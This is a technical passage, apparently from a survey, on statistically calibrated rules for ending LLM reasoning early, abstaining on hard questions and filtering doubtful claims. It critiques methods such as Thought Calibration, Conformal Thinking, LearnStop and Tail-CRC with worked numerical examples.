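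The same issue arises when a system combines several decisions, such as when to stop reasoning and which claims to delete afterwards. Two separate 5% guarantees allow a combined failure rate of up to 10%. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) considers how separate checks at each stage can control the risk of a complete cascade, a system that can pass a question on to further models.

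Calibrating the whole policy does not protect against a change in the questions. Xie and colleagues calibrated on GSM8K and compared their phrase count with a score based on the model's confidence in its answer. On a closely related set of answerable questions, the phrase count wrongly stopped 5.4% of the time and the confidence score 5.1%. On mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, the rates were 2.6% for the phrase count and 20.2% for the confidence score. Dong and colleagues found that policies calibrated on one task exceeded a 5% risk target on another in 18 of 44 pairs. Recalibrating on the new task brought the risk under the target in every pair.

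### Replaying recorded traces

One complete run per question is enough to calibrate a stopping rule over all candidate thresholds, because stopping doesn't change the text that came before. If a rule would end a trace after 512 tokens, its output is the first 512 tokens of the full trace.

The developer therefore records each full trace once, with the score and provisional answer at every check. For any threshold, software can then find the first check at which the rule would have stopped and the answer the user would have received.

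The trace about Allen's age can test two simple rules in this way, without the model writing anything new. A rule that stops when two consecutive provisional answers agree would have stopped at 128 tokens and returned 99, which is wrong. A rule that requires three consecutive answers to agree would have stopped at 1,024 tokens with the right answer. After subtracting the tokens used for seven provisional answers, it would have saved fewer than ten tokens.

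Replay works only if requests for provisional answers don't affect the rest of the trace. Dong and colleagues make these requests on a copy, so that the model continues from the original text. The records must also contain everything the rule uses, including the model's internal activations if the rule relies on a probe. The deployed model, prompts and sampling settings must match those used for the recordings. A recorded trace can show the effect of stopping earlier, but not what the model would have written if it had reasoned for longer.

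Filtering can use replay too, because deleting claims from a finished answer doesn't change what the model wrote. Mohri and Hashimoto could therefore evaluate every threshold on the same 50 answers per dataset.

### Why steering needs new samples

Steering means changing what the model writes next, for example by inserting a hint, rejecting a step or asking for a new version. The threshold then affects the later text. Suppose a system rewrites every step with a doubt score above 0.5. A recorded trace may contain a step that scored 0.6, but it doesn't contain the replacement or the text that would have followed. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would trigger other rewrites and lead to different text. Scientific Feasibility Control, which rewrites from the last accepted sentence, has this problem.

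The direct solution is to run the complete steered system on the calibration questions at every threshold. This preserves the whole-trace argument but requires new text and new labels for each one. Emmenegger and colleagues considered this too resource-intensive for their method, which changes the probabilities of whole answers to favour those whose trust score, the product of the claim ratings, is at least τ. Each τ gives a different distribution of answers, so fixed-sequence testing would require a list of thresholds in advance and new samples for each one.

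They instead draw 20 ordinary answers to each calibration question and calculate what would happen if the system chose only among those that pass. They also add an abstention with a starting probability β, which they set to 0.1, so that a safe response always remains. For one question, the estimated risk is

(1−β) × (share that pass and contain an error) / [β + (1−β) × (share that pass)].

If 12 of the 20 answers pass and three of those contain an error, the estimated risk is 0.135/0.64, or about 21%. A stricter threshold that removes one correct answer raises it to 0.135/0.595, or about 23%. Because the risk can rise as the threshold gets stricter, Emmenegger and colleagues use the usual fix for non-monotone losses, which assigns each threshold the highest value found at that threshold or any stricter one.

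The finite-sample guarantee applies if the deployed system draws a set of answers to each new question and selects from it in the same way as during calibration. For a sampler that draws from the full reweighted distribution, the guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of answers per calibration question grows. The method therefore needs many samples per question, but it avoids sampling again for every threshold. It also works with complete answers, so it doesn't show how to calibrate changes made partway through a reasoning trace. Wu and colleagues left the calibration of steering as an open question in 2025.

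### Conformal sets for the next token

Some conformal methods run while the model writes, but they apply to single tokens. They build on nucleus sampling, which picks each token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen level. According to Campos and colleagues, Ravfogel and colleagues (2023) found that these sets were poorly calibrated because language models tend to be overconfident, and that using larger models did not fix this. The conformal version by Ravfogel and colleagues groups predictions by entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over possible tokens, and calibrates each group separately.

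Ulmer and colleagues (2024) instead set a new threshold at each token. They look up similar contexts in the calibration data and give the closest ones more weight, which is meant to deal with the dependence between tokens. According to Campos and colleagues, this gave smaller sets than earlier methods while maintaining the desired coverage in translation and language modelling.

These methods don't guarantee that a sentence is true. After "The museum keeps", a set that allows both $117 and $127 contains the right continuation, but the model may still pick the wrong one. Coverage also weakens over a sequence. If each set had a 0.9 probability of containing the right token, independently of the others, all 20 sets in a 20-token sentence would contain the right token only 12% of the time. Because the sets only restrict which token comes next, they don't indicate when the model has reasoned long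 enough.

### When waiting for the end costs little

For short factual answers, filtering after generation is often the better choice. Stopping early saves few tokens in a biography of a few sentences, whereas a reasoning trace may continue for hundreds of tokens after the answer has settled. A filter that runs after generation can also use scores that need the complete answer. The main drawback for the user is the delay, because the system can't show the text until it has scored the claims and removed the doubtful ones.

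A biography can also contain correct claims after an early mistake. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, GPT-4's biography of the journalist Michael Valpy gave a date and place of birth in its second sentence. The filter removed that sentence and a later claim about award nominations, but kept the claims about his work for *The Globe and Mail*, his books on Canadian politics and history, and his university teaching. A rule that stopped at the first deleted claim would have returned only that Valpy is a Canadian journalist, author and lecturer.

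## Calibrating a rule that ends reasoning when the answer has settled

Wu and colleagues call their stopping rule Thought Calibration. After each step, it uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether more reasoning would change the answer. When the estimate reaches a threshold set by Learn then Test, the rule ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer from what it has written so far.

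### Reasoning as a growing graph

The method starts by idealising reasoning as a graph. Each distinct thought is a point, with the question at the root and arrows running from each thought to those that follow from it. Two wordings of the same idea share a point. A new step either adds a point or, when the model backtracks or repeats itself, returns to an existing one, so the graph never shrinks.

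In one example, the model has to count the fractions between 0 and 1 whose numerator and denominator, in lowest terms, multiply to 20!. Each of the eight primes in 20! must go entirely to the numerator or the denominator, which gives 2⁸ = 256 pairs. Only half of these have the smaller number on top, so the answer is 128. A model stopped just after finding the 256 pairs would give the wrong answer. Once the model has reached 128, checking the result again adds nothing to the graph.

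Wu and colleagues aim to stop reasoning when the graph has reached the form it would have at the maximum length. Ideally, reasoning would stop as soon as the graph contained a path to the right answer, but nobody knows during generation whether it does, and for some questions it never will. The graph motivates the method but is never constructed, unlike the dependency graphs used for coherent factuality. The probes predict simpler quantities instead.

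### Correct, consistent or repetitive

Wu and colleagues compare three scores. For all of them, a higher value is a stronger reason to stop.

- The **correctness** score estimates the probability that the model would answer correctly if it stopped now.
- The **consistency** score estimates the probability that its provisional answer matches the one it would give at full length.
- The **novel-leaf** score is high when a step attempts an answer but adds nothing new. It multiplies the probability of an attempt by one minus the probability of novelty, so a step with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.72.

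A stopping rule calibrated for correctness cannot always meet its target. If a model gets 30% of questions wrong even at full length, no stopping threshold can bring the share of wrong answers down to 10%. A rule calibrated for consistency, meaning agreement with the model's full-length answer, can meet any target, because letting the model run to full length always gives that answer. Consistency labels also come from the model's own answers, so a developer can calibrate on users' questions without knowing the correct answers.

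However, a consistent answer can be wrong. The table compares the two criteria with Dong and colleagues' lost-correct risk, which counts only correct answers lost by stopping.

| Answer at the stop | Answer at full length | Correctness | Consistency | Lost-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | success | success | success |
| right | wrong | success | failure | success |
| wrong | right | failure | failure | failure |
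| wrong | the same wrong answer | failure | success | success |
| wrong | a different wrong answer | failure | failure | success |

When stopping early replaces a right answer with a wrong one, the two answers are inconsistent, so a limit on inconsistency also limits how far stopping can reduce accuracy. It does not limit how often the full-length answers are wrong.

Wang and colleagues call Thought Calibration a "stop-when-stable" method and object that it doesn't separate answers that have settled because they are right from problems the model cannot solve. Their own correctness loss counts a failure only if the confidence score crosses the threshold while the current answer is wrong. Because this loss ignores wrong answers from traces that run to full length, a threshold that no trace reaches has no failures, and strict targets can always be met by setting the threshold that high.

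### From activations to a stopping decision

The software processes a trace as follows:

1. Split the text into steps at blank lines, using sections that contain "wait" or "but".
2. Average the model's last-layer activations over all the tokens in a step, because those of single tokens vary a lot.
3. Compress this average to 256 numbers with principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
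4. Turn the 256 numbers into a probability with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum.
5. Average the probabilities over ten steps, and stop when the result is at least λ.

This takes very little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations and no second model has to read the text.

One of the test questions concerns the sequence 3, 15, 24, 48, …, the multiples of 3 that are one less than a perfect square. The task is to find the remainder when the 1,994th term is divided by 1,000. That term is 2992² − 1, so the answer is 63. The trace has 48 steps, and the consistency probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave these scores:

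| Step | Content | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | restates the problem | 0.104 |
| 2 | works out which squares qualify | 0.067 |
| 37 | reduces 2992 to 992 | 0.342 |
| 38 | gives the answer 63 for the first time | 0.717 |
| 39 | begins to check it | 0.646 |
| 40 | derives the term again | 0.479 |
| 41 | arrives at 63 a second time | 0.985 |

The score falls while the model checks its answer and rises above its earlier peak when the check succeeds. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that self-consistency is a good sign of correctness, though a single trace can only illustrate the idea.

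These must be the scores before smoothing, since an average over ten steps can't change by more than 0.1 from one step to the next. Smoothing protects against a single misleading score but delays the stop. With a threshold of 0.70, stopping on the raw scores would end this trace at step 38 and save ten steps. If steps 32 to 36 scored the same as step 37, and the steps after 41 the same as step 41, the ten-step average would first exceed 0.70 at step 45, saving only three steps.

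### What does the threshold control?

To set the threshold, Wu and colleagues assign a loss to the step where the rule stops. If f is the consistency score there, then

loss = 1 − f if the answer matches the full-length answer, and f if it does not.

This is the gap between the probe's prediction and the truth, so it measures the probe's error rather than the harm done by stopping. Three hypothetical cases show how far that error and that harm can differ.

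| Stops | Average loss | Answers changed by stopping |
|---|---|---|
| All score 0.85, and no answer changes | 0.15 | 0% |
| 95% score 0.95 and keep the answer; 5% score 0.90 and change it | 0.09 | 5% |
| All happen at step 1 with a score of 0.05, and every answer changes | 0.05 | 100% |

With a 10% limit on the average loss, the harmless rule in the first row fails and the disastrous one in the last row passes. The last row's probe has almost no error because it correctly predicts that the answer has not settled.

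The loss still gives a bound on harm if the threshold is high. A stop that changes the answer has a score of at least λ, so it contributes at least λ to the total loss. If the average loss is at most α, then

share of questions whose answer changes ≤ α/λ.

At α = 0.1, a threshold of 0.8 limits changed answers to 12.5%, and a threshold of 0.5 limits them to 20%. At a threshold of 0.1 or below, the bound is useless. In practice, the order of testing gives some protection. Wu and colleagues test thresholds from highest to lowest until one fails. A probe is likely to make its largest errors at middling scores, so testing will probably stop before it reaches the very low thresholds. Typical probes follow this pattern, but the theorem neither assumes nor guarantees it.

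A second problem is that Wu and colleagues compute the p-value with the binomial formula, which suits losses of exactly 0 or 1, while their loss can take any value in between. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) fix both problems in *Online Reasoning Calibration*, a later paper with several of the same authors. They count each stop as either a success or a failure, and note that fractional losses need a different p-value.

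The printed formula also uses a single number for both the target error rate α and the certification error δ. This is conventional at 0.05, but at 0.5, the loosest level in the experiments, the formula would certify an error rate of at most 50%, and that guarantee could fail for half of all calibration sets.

### Rejected thresholds are the valid ones

In Learn then Test, Angelopoulos and colleagues certify a threshold by rejecting the hypothesis that its risk is too high. One sentence in Wu and colleagues' paper reverses this logic, defining the valid thresholds as those for which they "fail to reject" that hypothesis.

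Taken literally, the sentence would make the worst thresholds valid. If 135 of 450 calibration questions failed at a 10% target, the p-value would be close to 1, so the test would not reject the hypothesis and the threshold would count as safe. With very few calibration examples, almost every threshold would count as safe.

The numbered procedure that follows correctly returns the last rejected threshold, so the mistake is in the description and may not have affected the results. Wu and colleagues kept the incorrect sentence in the conference version of November 2025, but Zhou and colleagues correctly describe the chosen threshold as the most aggressive one that the test rejected.

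### Up to 60% fewer tokens on 50 questions

The main experiment used s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 difficult mathematics and science questions. Wu and colleagues trained the probes on 500 of them, calibrated the thresholds on 450 and tested on the remaining 50. They used three models: QwQ 32B, and versions of Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

For all three models, the probes cut thinking tokens by more than half with little effect on accuracy, and by up to 60%. The consistency and novel-leaf rules were well calibrated at targets below 10% and more erratic above that. The correctness rule was overconfident, especially at strict targets, because the test set included questions that the models could not solve however long they reasoned.

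Fifty questions are too few to check a strict target. If a model answers 35 of them correctly at full length, each lost answer is almost 3% of its full-length accuracy, so a 5% target allows only one loss. Wu and colleagues ran each experiment once. They split the dataset in its original order instead of at random, so exchangeability depends on that order carrying no information.

Their calibration plots compare accuracy after stopping, as a share of full-length accuracy, with one minus the target. This ratio differs from both the probe's error and the share of changed answers. If stopping early makes five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although ten answers have changed.

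DeepSeek-R1 itself generated the full-length traces in the dataset used for this test, so the thresholds carry no guarantee for traces that the three models generate.

Wu and colleagues then applied the Qwen probes, without recalibrating them, to three benchmarks: AIME 24 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science with multiple-choice answers) and MATH-500. The saving was at most 20%. The consistency rule generally kept its losses within the target, but the correctness rule was again overconfident, even though its training used the right answers. Accuracy on AIME 24 rose slightly, but that benchmark has only 30 questions, so one more right answer adds over three percentage points.

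### A larger test of the same probe

Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with 3,000 training, 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test problems, using Qwen2.5-32B and δ = 0.05. These are the results for the original type of probe with consistency labels:

| Target α | Reasoning steps saved | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.6% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 34.5% | 9.8% |
| 15% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| 20% | 57.3% | 19.7% |

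A saving close to 60% therefore required accepting errors on about one question in five. At a 10% target, the saving was about a third. With correctness labels, the probe saved more (38.0% at the 10% target), but its error rate was slightly above the target at all four levels. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows one calibration set in 20 to miss its target, but a certified threshold would normally keep the error rate somewhat below the target.

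The error rate excludes problems that the model never solves, because stopping can't make those answers worse. Users can't tell which problems these are, so they will see more wrong answers than the table shows. Zhou and colleagues also count every step after the first correct answer as correct, so they record no error if the model later switches to a wrong answer and the rule stops there.

On other benchmarks, the consistency threshold was sometimes far too strict and sometimes far too lax. With a 10% error target, it saved 24% of the steps on MATH-500 with an error rate of 0.4%, so a looser threshold would have saved more. On GPQA Diamond it saved 60%, but the error rate was 33%, a much less encouraging result than the 2025 one on the same benchmark. Part of the difference may come from the measure, since accuracy doesn't change when as many answers become right as become wrong.

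Zhou and colleagues' own method adjusts the probe during each trace. After every step that doesn't trigger a stop, it changes the probe's weights slightly to lower the score of similar steps. A step then scores highly only if it looks unlike the earlier ones, as the step where the model finds the answer often does. The method resets the weights before each new question, so whole traces remain exchangeable and the calibration covers both the adjustments and the stopping rule.

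At a 10% target with consistency labels, adapting to each trace raised the saving from 34.5% to 40.7%. On MATH-500 the saving rose much more, from 24% to between 56% and 64% depending on the version, with errors below 2%. But on GPQA Diamond the error rate stayed at 32% to 33%, so the rule still needed to be recalibrated on the new kind of question.

### The external model now works in advance

Thought Calibration doesn't use an external language model to decide when to stop, but it still uses Qwen 3 32B to label the probes' training data in advance. For the consistency labels, Qwen checks whether the provisional answer at a step matches the answer reached after full-length reasoning. For the correctness labels, it checks whether the provisional answer matches the reference answer.

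This takes a lot of work because every step can need its own provisional answer and comparison. Zhou and colleagues' 3,000 training problems produced about 150,000 labelled steps.

Wrong labels remain a risk. Under the instructions for judging novelty, a step is useful only if it is both correct and new. If Qwen follows them, a new but mistaken idea gets the same label as a repetition. The novel-leaf probe may then learn to stop too early, when the model first tries a wrong answer. The damage is limited because Wu and colleagues calibrate this probe on whether the answer is consistent, which is easier to verify than novelty.

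The probes overfit their training questions. On those questions, a randomly chosen step with a settled answer got a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen unsettled one 92% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. On the calibration questions, this fell to between 70% and 79%. Wu and colleagues chose linear probes to limit overfitting, and larger networks did not do consistently better. The threshold is still valid because it is calibrated on separate questions, but a weaker probe saves fewer tokens.

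Dong and colleagues mention two other stopping rules learned from activations that lack a statistical guarantee, one by Liu and Wang (2025) and TERMINATOR (2026), which predicts where the final answer first appears. Dong and colleagues' own learned rule is also calibrated. They train it on labels that match the risk they certify, which avoids the mismatch between the probe's error and the harm of stopping.

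### Predicting the answer before any reasoning

If activations can show that an answer has settled, they might do so before the model writes anything. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which answer Llama-3.1-8B would give after writing an explanation. If a probe is confident enough, the system returns its prediction and the model writes nothing. Otherwise, the model explains and answers as usual.

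Across 27 text classification datasets, including multiple-choice questions, sentiment analysis and fact checking, this cut the computation used for generation by 65% on average. Accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points on any dataset and rose slightly on average. It could rise because the model was more likely to be wrong where the probe mispredicted its answer. When Ashok and May trained and calibrated the probes on other datasets of the same kind, computation fell by 81% and accuracy by 2.3 points on average.

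The probes could also predict whether the model would refuse a request. On a set of harmful and harmless requests, they made a confident prediction for 83% of prompts and were right more than 90% of the time. They were much less useful for predicting whether the model would express low confidence in its answer, typically making a prediction for only about 4% of prompts.

Ashok and May call these probes conformal, but their threshold lacks the usual conformal guarantee. They choose the lowest confidence cut-off at which at least 90% of the confident predictions on a validation set are right. This rule doesn't account for chance. A cut-off that leaves ten confident predictions passes if nine are right, but a probe that is right only 75% of the time would get at least nine right in 24% of such samples. The theorem they cite covers how often a prediction set contains the true label, not how often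 the accepted predictions are right. In one test of predicting whether the model would format its output correctly, accuracy on confident predictions was as low as 84%.

The probes did worse when the model's output was long, which makes them less promising for reasoning models. They were also close to chance at predicting whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong. Wu and colleagues' correctness probes, which use activations recorded during the reasoning, ranked a correct step above an incorrect one 77% to 85% of the time on calibration questions. The models and questions differ, but the contrast suggests that evidence about correctness may appear only as the model works on the problem.

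*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes an even simpler probe for yes/no questions. It takes the model's average activation just before reasoning begins on questions it goes on to answer "yes", and subtracts the average for those it answers "no". The more closely a new question's activation aligns with the resulting direction, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes".

### Has the model decided, or is it about to name an answer?

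A probe may predict an answer well because the model is about to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles in which the model discusses several candidate answers. They trained two probes on the same activations, taken just before the model named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted that candidate and the other predicted the final answer.

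For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 97% of the time, against 23% by chance, and the second was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. In Qwen's conclusions, a probe for the final answer was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the answer appeared, 86% one token before, and 39% two tokens after. A high reading could therefore reflect only the fact that the next word was the answer.

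The scores in the trace about perfect squares fit this explanation too. They peaked at steps 38 and 41, where the model stated the answer, and dropped in between. Thought Calibration averages activations over a whole step, including the tokens that spell out the answer, so the probe may respond partly to the act of stating an answer. The model also states an answer when it proposes one that it later rejects.

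Han and colleagues also found the opposite result in another experiment. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length about multiple-choice questions, a probe with access to all the reasoning so far predicted the final answer much better than it predicted the next candidate mentioned. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so they could not tell which difference reversed the result. If a model often states answers and later abandons them, a probe that mainly detects the wording of an answer will need a high threshold and will save little reasoning.

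## Giving up on hard questions, and the comparison with a fixed token budget

A rule that waits for the model to become confident saves no tokens on a question the model cannot solve. The score never reaches the threshold, so the model reasons until it runs out of tokens and then usually gives a wrong answer. Thought Calibration can end some of these traces early, because the model may also settle on a wrong answer, but the user then receives that answer like any other. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues released Conformal Thinking, which has an upper threshold, at which the model answers, and a lower one for questions the model cannot solve, at which the system gives up and returns no answer.

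### A lower threshold that rises

The method scores the trace at every blank line. One version has the model write an answer at that point and uses the average log probability of the answer's tokens as the score. Other versions use the entropy of the next token, a probe, or the number of tokens so far. Higher scores mean more trust, and the model answers once the score reaches the upper threshold λ₊.

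A constant lower threshold would catch only traces whose confidence falls, but confidence on an unsolvable problem may just fluctuate without rising. Wang and colleagues therefore raise the lower threshold as the model uses up its budget:

λ₋ = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−c(w − sB)))

Here w is the number of tokens used so far and B is the full budget. The threshold rises from near l towards u as w increases. The parameter c sets how steeply it rises, and s sets the fraction of the budget at which it is halfway between l and u.

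Suppose the budget is 10,000 tokens, with l = 0, u = 0.9, s = 0.5 and c = 0.001. The lower threshold is about 0.04 after 2,000 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000. A trace whose confidence stays at 0.4 ends after about 4,800 tokens without an answer. If another trace stays above the lower threshold and reaches an upper threshold of 0.9 after 4,500 tokens, the model answers at that point.

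### Two kinds of mistake

The upper threshold fails when it stops the model at a wrong answer, which counts as a loss of 1. The lower threshold fails when it makes the model give up on a question the model would have solved. The loss is then the share of steps, from the stop to the end of the budget, at which the model's provisional answer would be right.

Suppose a trace has ten steps and the lower threshold ends it at step 4, so seven steps count. If the provisional answer would be right from step 7 onwards, the loss is 4/7, or 0.57. If it would be right only at step 10, the loss is 1/7, or 0.14, although the user loses a correct final answer in both cases. A 5% limit on this loss can therefore allow the system to abandon solvable questions more than 5% of the time. If they all resembled the second case, they could make up 35% of all questions.

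Several thresholds may meet the risk targets, so Wang and colleagues choose the one that wastes the least reasoning. For the upper threshold, waste is the share of the budget used after the first right answer. A model that first reaches the right answer at step 3 of 10 and stops at step 7 wastes 40% of its budget. For the lower threshold, waste is the share of the budget used on steps with a wrong provisional answer.

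### What 50 questions can support

Wang and colleagues calibrate with an upper confidence bound, which adds a safety margin to the average loss on the calibration set. A threshold passes if

average loss + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) ≤ α.

The margin comes from the Hoeffding inequality and shrinks as the number of questions n grows. At δ = 0.05 and n = 50, it is about 0.17, so no threshold can pass at a target below 17%, even with no failures. A 10% target needs at least 150 questions, and a 5% target needs at least 600. For yes-or-no losses, such as the one for the upper threshold, the exact binomial test needs only 29 and 59 questions for the same targets.

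They tested the procedure with Qwen3-8B on 1,011 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, using 40 random splits with 50 calibration questions each. Without the margin, the average test risk met the target, but the risk exceeded it on many individual splits. The problem was worst for the lower threshold, which has more settings to overfit. With the margin, the test risk stayed below the target across splits. This is reassuring about validity, but with a margin this large, the risk was unlikely to exceed the target.

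The guarantee has several gaps. The bound covers one threshold fixed in advance, but Wang and colleagues search many thresholds and several scores without correcting for the number of candidates. For a single score, no correction is needed if the risk never rises as the threshold becomes stricter and the search stops at the first failure. They assume that the risk never rises, but it can. For example, a model may have the right answer at a confidence of 0.7, then switch to a wrong one and reach 0.85. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 would then replace the right answer with the wrong one.

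They also choose the upper threshold first, then the lower one with the upper one fixed. Testing all pairs of thresholds with Learn then Test would be more rigorous, but they found that the shortcut worked as well in practice.

Wang and colleagues also warn that the lower threshold could undermine the upper threshold's guarantee. Suppose the system gives 90 right answers and ten wrong ones. If a bad lower threshold makes it give up on 45 of the questions it would have answered correctly and none of the others, the error rate among the remaining 55 answers rises from 10% to 18%. However, their loss for the upper threshold averages over all questions, and the number of wrong answers is still ten. Giving up can never add a wrong answer, so a limit on that average still holds, but it does not limit the error rate among the answers users see.

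### When giving up saves tokens

To test how much the lower threshold helps, Wang and colleagues mixed AIME and GPQA questions in solvable-to-unsolvable ratios of 3:1, 1:1 and 1:3. They counted a question as solvable if Qwen3-8B got it right with its full budget. When most questions were solvable, the upper threshold alone achieved nearly all the savings. In the other two mixes, many traces never reached the upper threshold and ran to the limit, so adding the lower threshold gave similar accuracy with clearly fewer tokens. As intended, most solvable questions stopped at the upper threshold and most unsolvable ones stopped at the lower.

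In another test, the procedure chose the most efficient score for each risk target. For Qwen3-8B on AIME, it consistently chose the probe. But the probe was trained on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, and the test problems came from 1983 to 2025, so the probe may look better than it would on new problems.

### The same budget for every question

A much simpler way to stop a model on hard questions is to cut off every trace after the same number of tokens. Dong and colleagues certify such a fixed budget and use it as the baseline for more sophisticated rules. All their rules return an answer, whereas Conformal Thinking can give up without one.

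They set the same limit on lost-correct risk for every rule. This risk is the share of all questions that full reasoning gets right and the early answer gets wrong. In their question about Allen's age, the model reasoned for 1,060 tokens, but its provisional answers were right from 512 tokens on. A fixed budget of 512 tokens uses 517 including the answer, about half as many as full reasoning. A rule that requires provisional answers along the way and stops at 768 tokens uses 796, so it saves only a quarter.

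The fixed budget looks good on this question because 512 tokens suits it, but in use one length has to serve almost every question. Dong and colleagues list budgets at intervals of 128 tokens up to 1,024 and 256 tokens beyond that. They test the budgets from longest to shortest with the binomial test and stop at the first failure. With 660 calibration questions, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, a budget passes if it loses at most 23 of them.

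Their learned rule, LearnStop, can request provisional answers at 14 points between 0 and 12,288 tokens. At each point, a logistic regression estimates whether stopping is safe, meaning that the provisional answer is right or that full reasoning would be wrong anyway. Its eight features include the tokens used, the model's confidence, agreement with earlier answers and the frequency of words such as "wait". When they trained the same classifier only to recognise right answers, its savings on mathematics with the Qwen3 models were 4 to 10 percentage points lower.

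Across 15 combinations of model and task, LearnStop saved an average of 22.7% of tokens at α = 0.05, and the fixed budget saved 20.5%. The small difference hides large ones in both directions:

| Task and model | Fixed budget saves | LearnStop saves | Full reasoning is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% | 3% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% | 8% |
| MATH-500, R1-Llama-8B | 21.2% | 14.9% | 27% |
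| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% | 18% |
| MMLU-Pro, R1-Llama-8B | 30.2% | 23.9% | 40% |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% | 37% |

R1-Llama-8B is a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects.

The last column partly explains the reversals. If the model gets a question wrong even with full reasoning, cutting its trace short adds no risk. A fixed budget cuts every such trace that exceeds its length, including those in which the model never settles on an answer. On MMLU-Pro, these questions account for 12 to 20 points of the fixed budget's saving, depending on the model. To that extent, a fixed budget serves the same purpose as Conformal Thinking's lower threshold, without having to identify the questions the model will get wrong.

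GPQA Diamond has just as many of these questions but gives the opposite result, because the models reach some right answers there very late. For one in ten of the questions that the Qwen3 models eventually answer correctly, the answer settles only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 3,100 on MMLU-Pro. A fixed budget has to be long enough for these questions, whereas LearnStop can stop early on easier ones.

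The ranking also depends on how much risk the developer accepts. In eight of the 15 combinations, the better rule changed at least once as α rose from 5% to 20%. On GPQA Diamond with Qwen3-32B, LearnStop went from 14.6 points ahead to 3.6 points behind. Small differences may also be unstable. When Dong and colleagues resampled the traces for MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-8B, the gap ranged from 5.2 points in favour of the fixed budget to 3.4 points in favour of LearnStop.

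Rules that use a single signal did worse. A policy that could choose among confidence, entropy, a sudden jump in confidence and agreement between consecutive answers saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. A model is sometimes confident in a wrong answer that it would later have corrected, so a 5% target requires a very strict threshold. This is a reason for caution about confidence-based stopping in general, although Dong and colleagues tested their own versions of these signals, not the published systems.

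The choice of statistical test affected the savings more than the choice of rule. Replacing the binomial test with the Hoeffding inequality, which Conformal Thinking uses for its margin, cut LearnStop's average saving from 22.7% to 0.9% and the fixed budget's from 20.5% to 1.1%. With 660 questions, the Hoeffding margin alone takes up 4.8 percentage points of a 5% target.

### Solving first, abstaining afterwards

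Some services impose a hard token limit on every response, so developers can't choose the budget. Without intervention, a reasoning model often reaches the limit before writing an answer. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026), two Qwen models with a limit of about 4,000 tokens did this on 88% to 99% of mathematics problems.

The usual remedy is budget forcing, which ends the reasoning partway and reserves the remaining tokens for the answer. On DAPO, a set of mathematics problems, budget forcing raised the share of problems Qwen3-8B answered correctly from 7.6% to 28.6%. It also raised the share answered incorrectly from 0.4% to 10.6%, because the model now had to answer problems it would otherwise have left unfinished.

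Chen and Li's method, Tail-CRC, released in November 2026, deals with solving and abstaining in separate stages:

1. Train the model to solve problems within the limit. A right answer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong or missing answer earns 0. They used 50 training updates on 400 problems.
2. Freeze the model and calibrate a threshold on a doubt score.
3. For each new problem, generate one answer and show it only if its score is below the threshold.

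A penalty of −1 for wrong answers during training can reduce them, but it also discourages the model from attempting hard problems. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, its expected reward is q − (1−q), which is negative when q is below one half, so the model does better by running out of tokens. It then makes fewer attempts and has fewer successes to learn from. In the experiments, the penalty cut Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on DAPO from 18.9% to 10.2%, but right answers also fell from 41.4% to 29.4%, and truncated responses rose from 36% to 58%.

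A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. The doubt score is the average surprise of the most surprising tenth of the tokens written after the reasoning ends. For a 40-token answer, it is the mean of the four largest surprises. Adding up all the surprises would penalise long answers, and looking only at the final result would miss doubt in the explanation. In one case, a score based only on the final result rejected the correct answer −(2 + √3), which the doubt score accepted. Averaging over all the tokens worked about as well, with each version ahead in 18 of 36 comparisons.

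Calibration uses conformal risk control. With 300 calibration problems and a 6.5% target, the threshold is the 19th smallest score among the wrong answers. At most 18 wrong answers then pass, and the expected share of new problems on which the system shows a wrong answer is at most 19/301, or 6.3%. If there are fewer than 19 wrong answers, the system shows every answer.

The table shows Qwen3-8B's right and wrong answers as shares of all problems. Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level problems. The last column is calculated from the column before it.

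| Problems and limit | Forced, untrained | Trained | Trained and calibrated | Wrong among answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 4,000 tokens | 28.6% / 10.6% | 41.4% / 18.9% | 33.9% / 7.1% | 17% |
| DAPO, 8,000 tokens | 53.2% / 14.6% | 57.5% / 26.4% | 39.1% / 5.9% | 13% |
| Omni-MATH, 4,000 tokens | 22.7% / 18.7% | 29.3% / 30.3% | 16.7% / 5.8% | 26% |
| Omni-MATH, 8,000 tokens | 31.0% / 31.3% | 38.8% / 41.8% | 18.0% / 6.5% | 27% |

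The first row exceeds the 6.5% target. The guarantee allows this because it holds only on average over calibration sets. When Chen and Li repeated the split 2,000 times, the average was 6.4%. Across models, limits and two targets, 28 of 36 calibrated settings met their target on the test problems.

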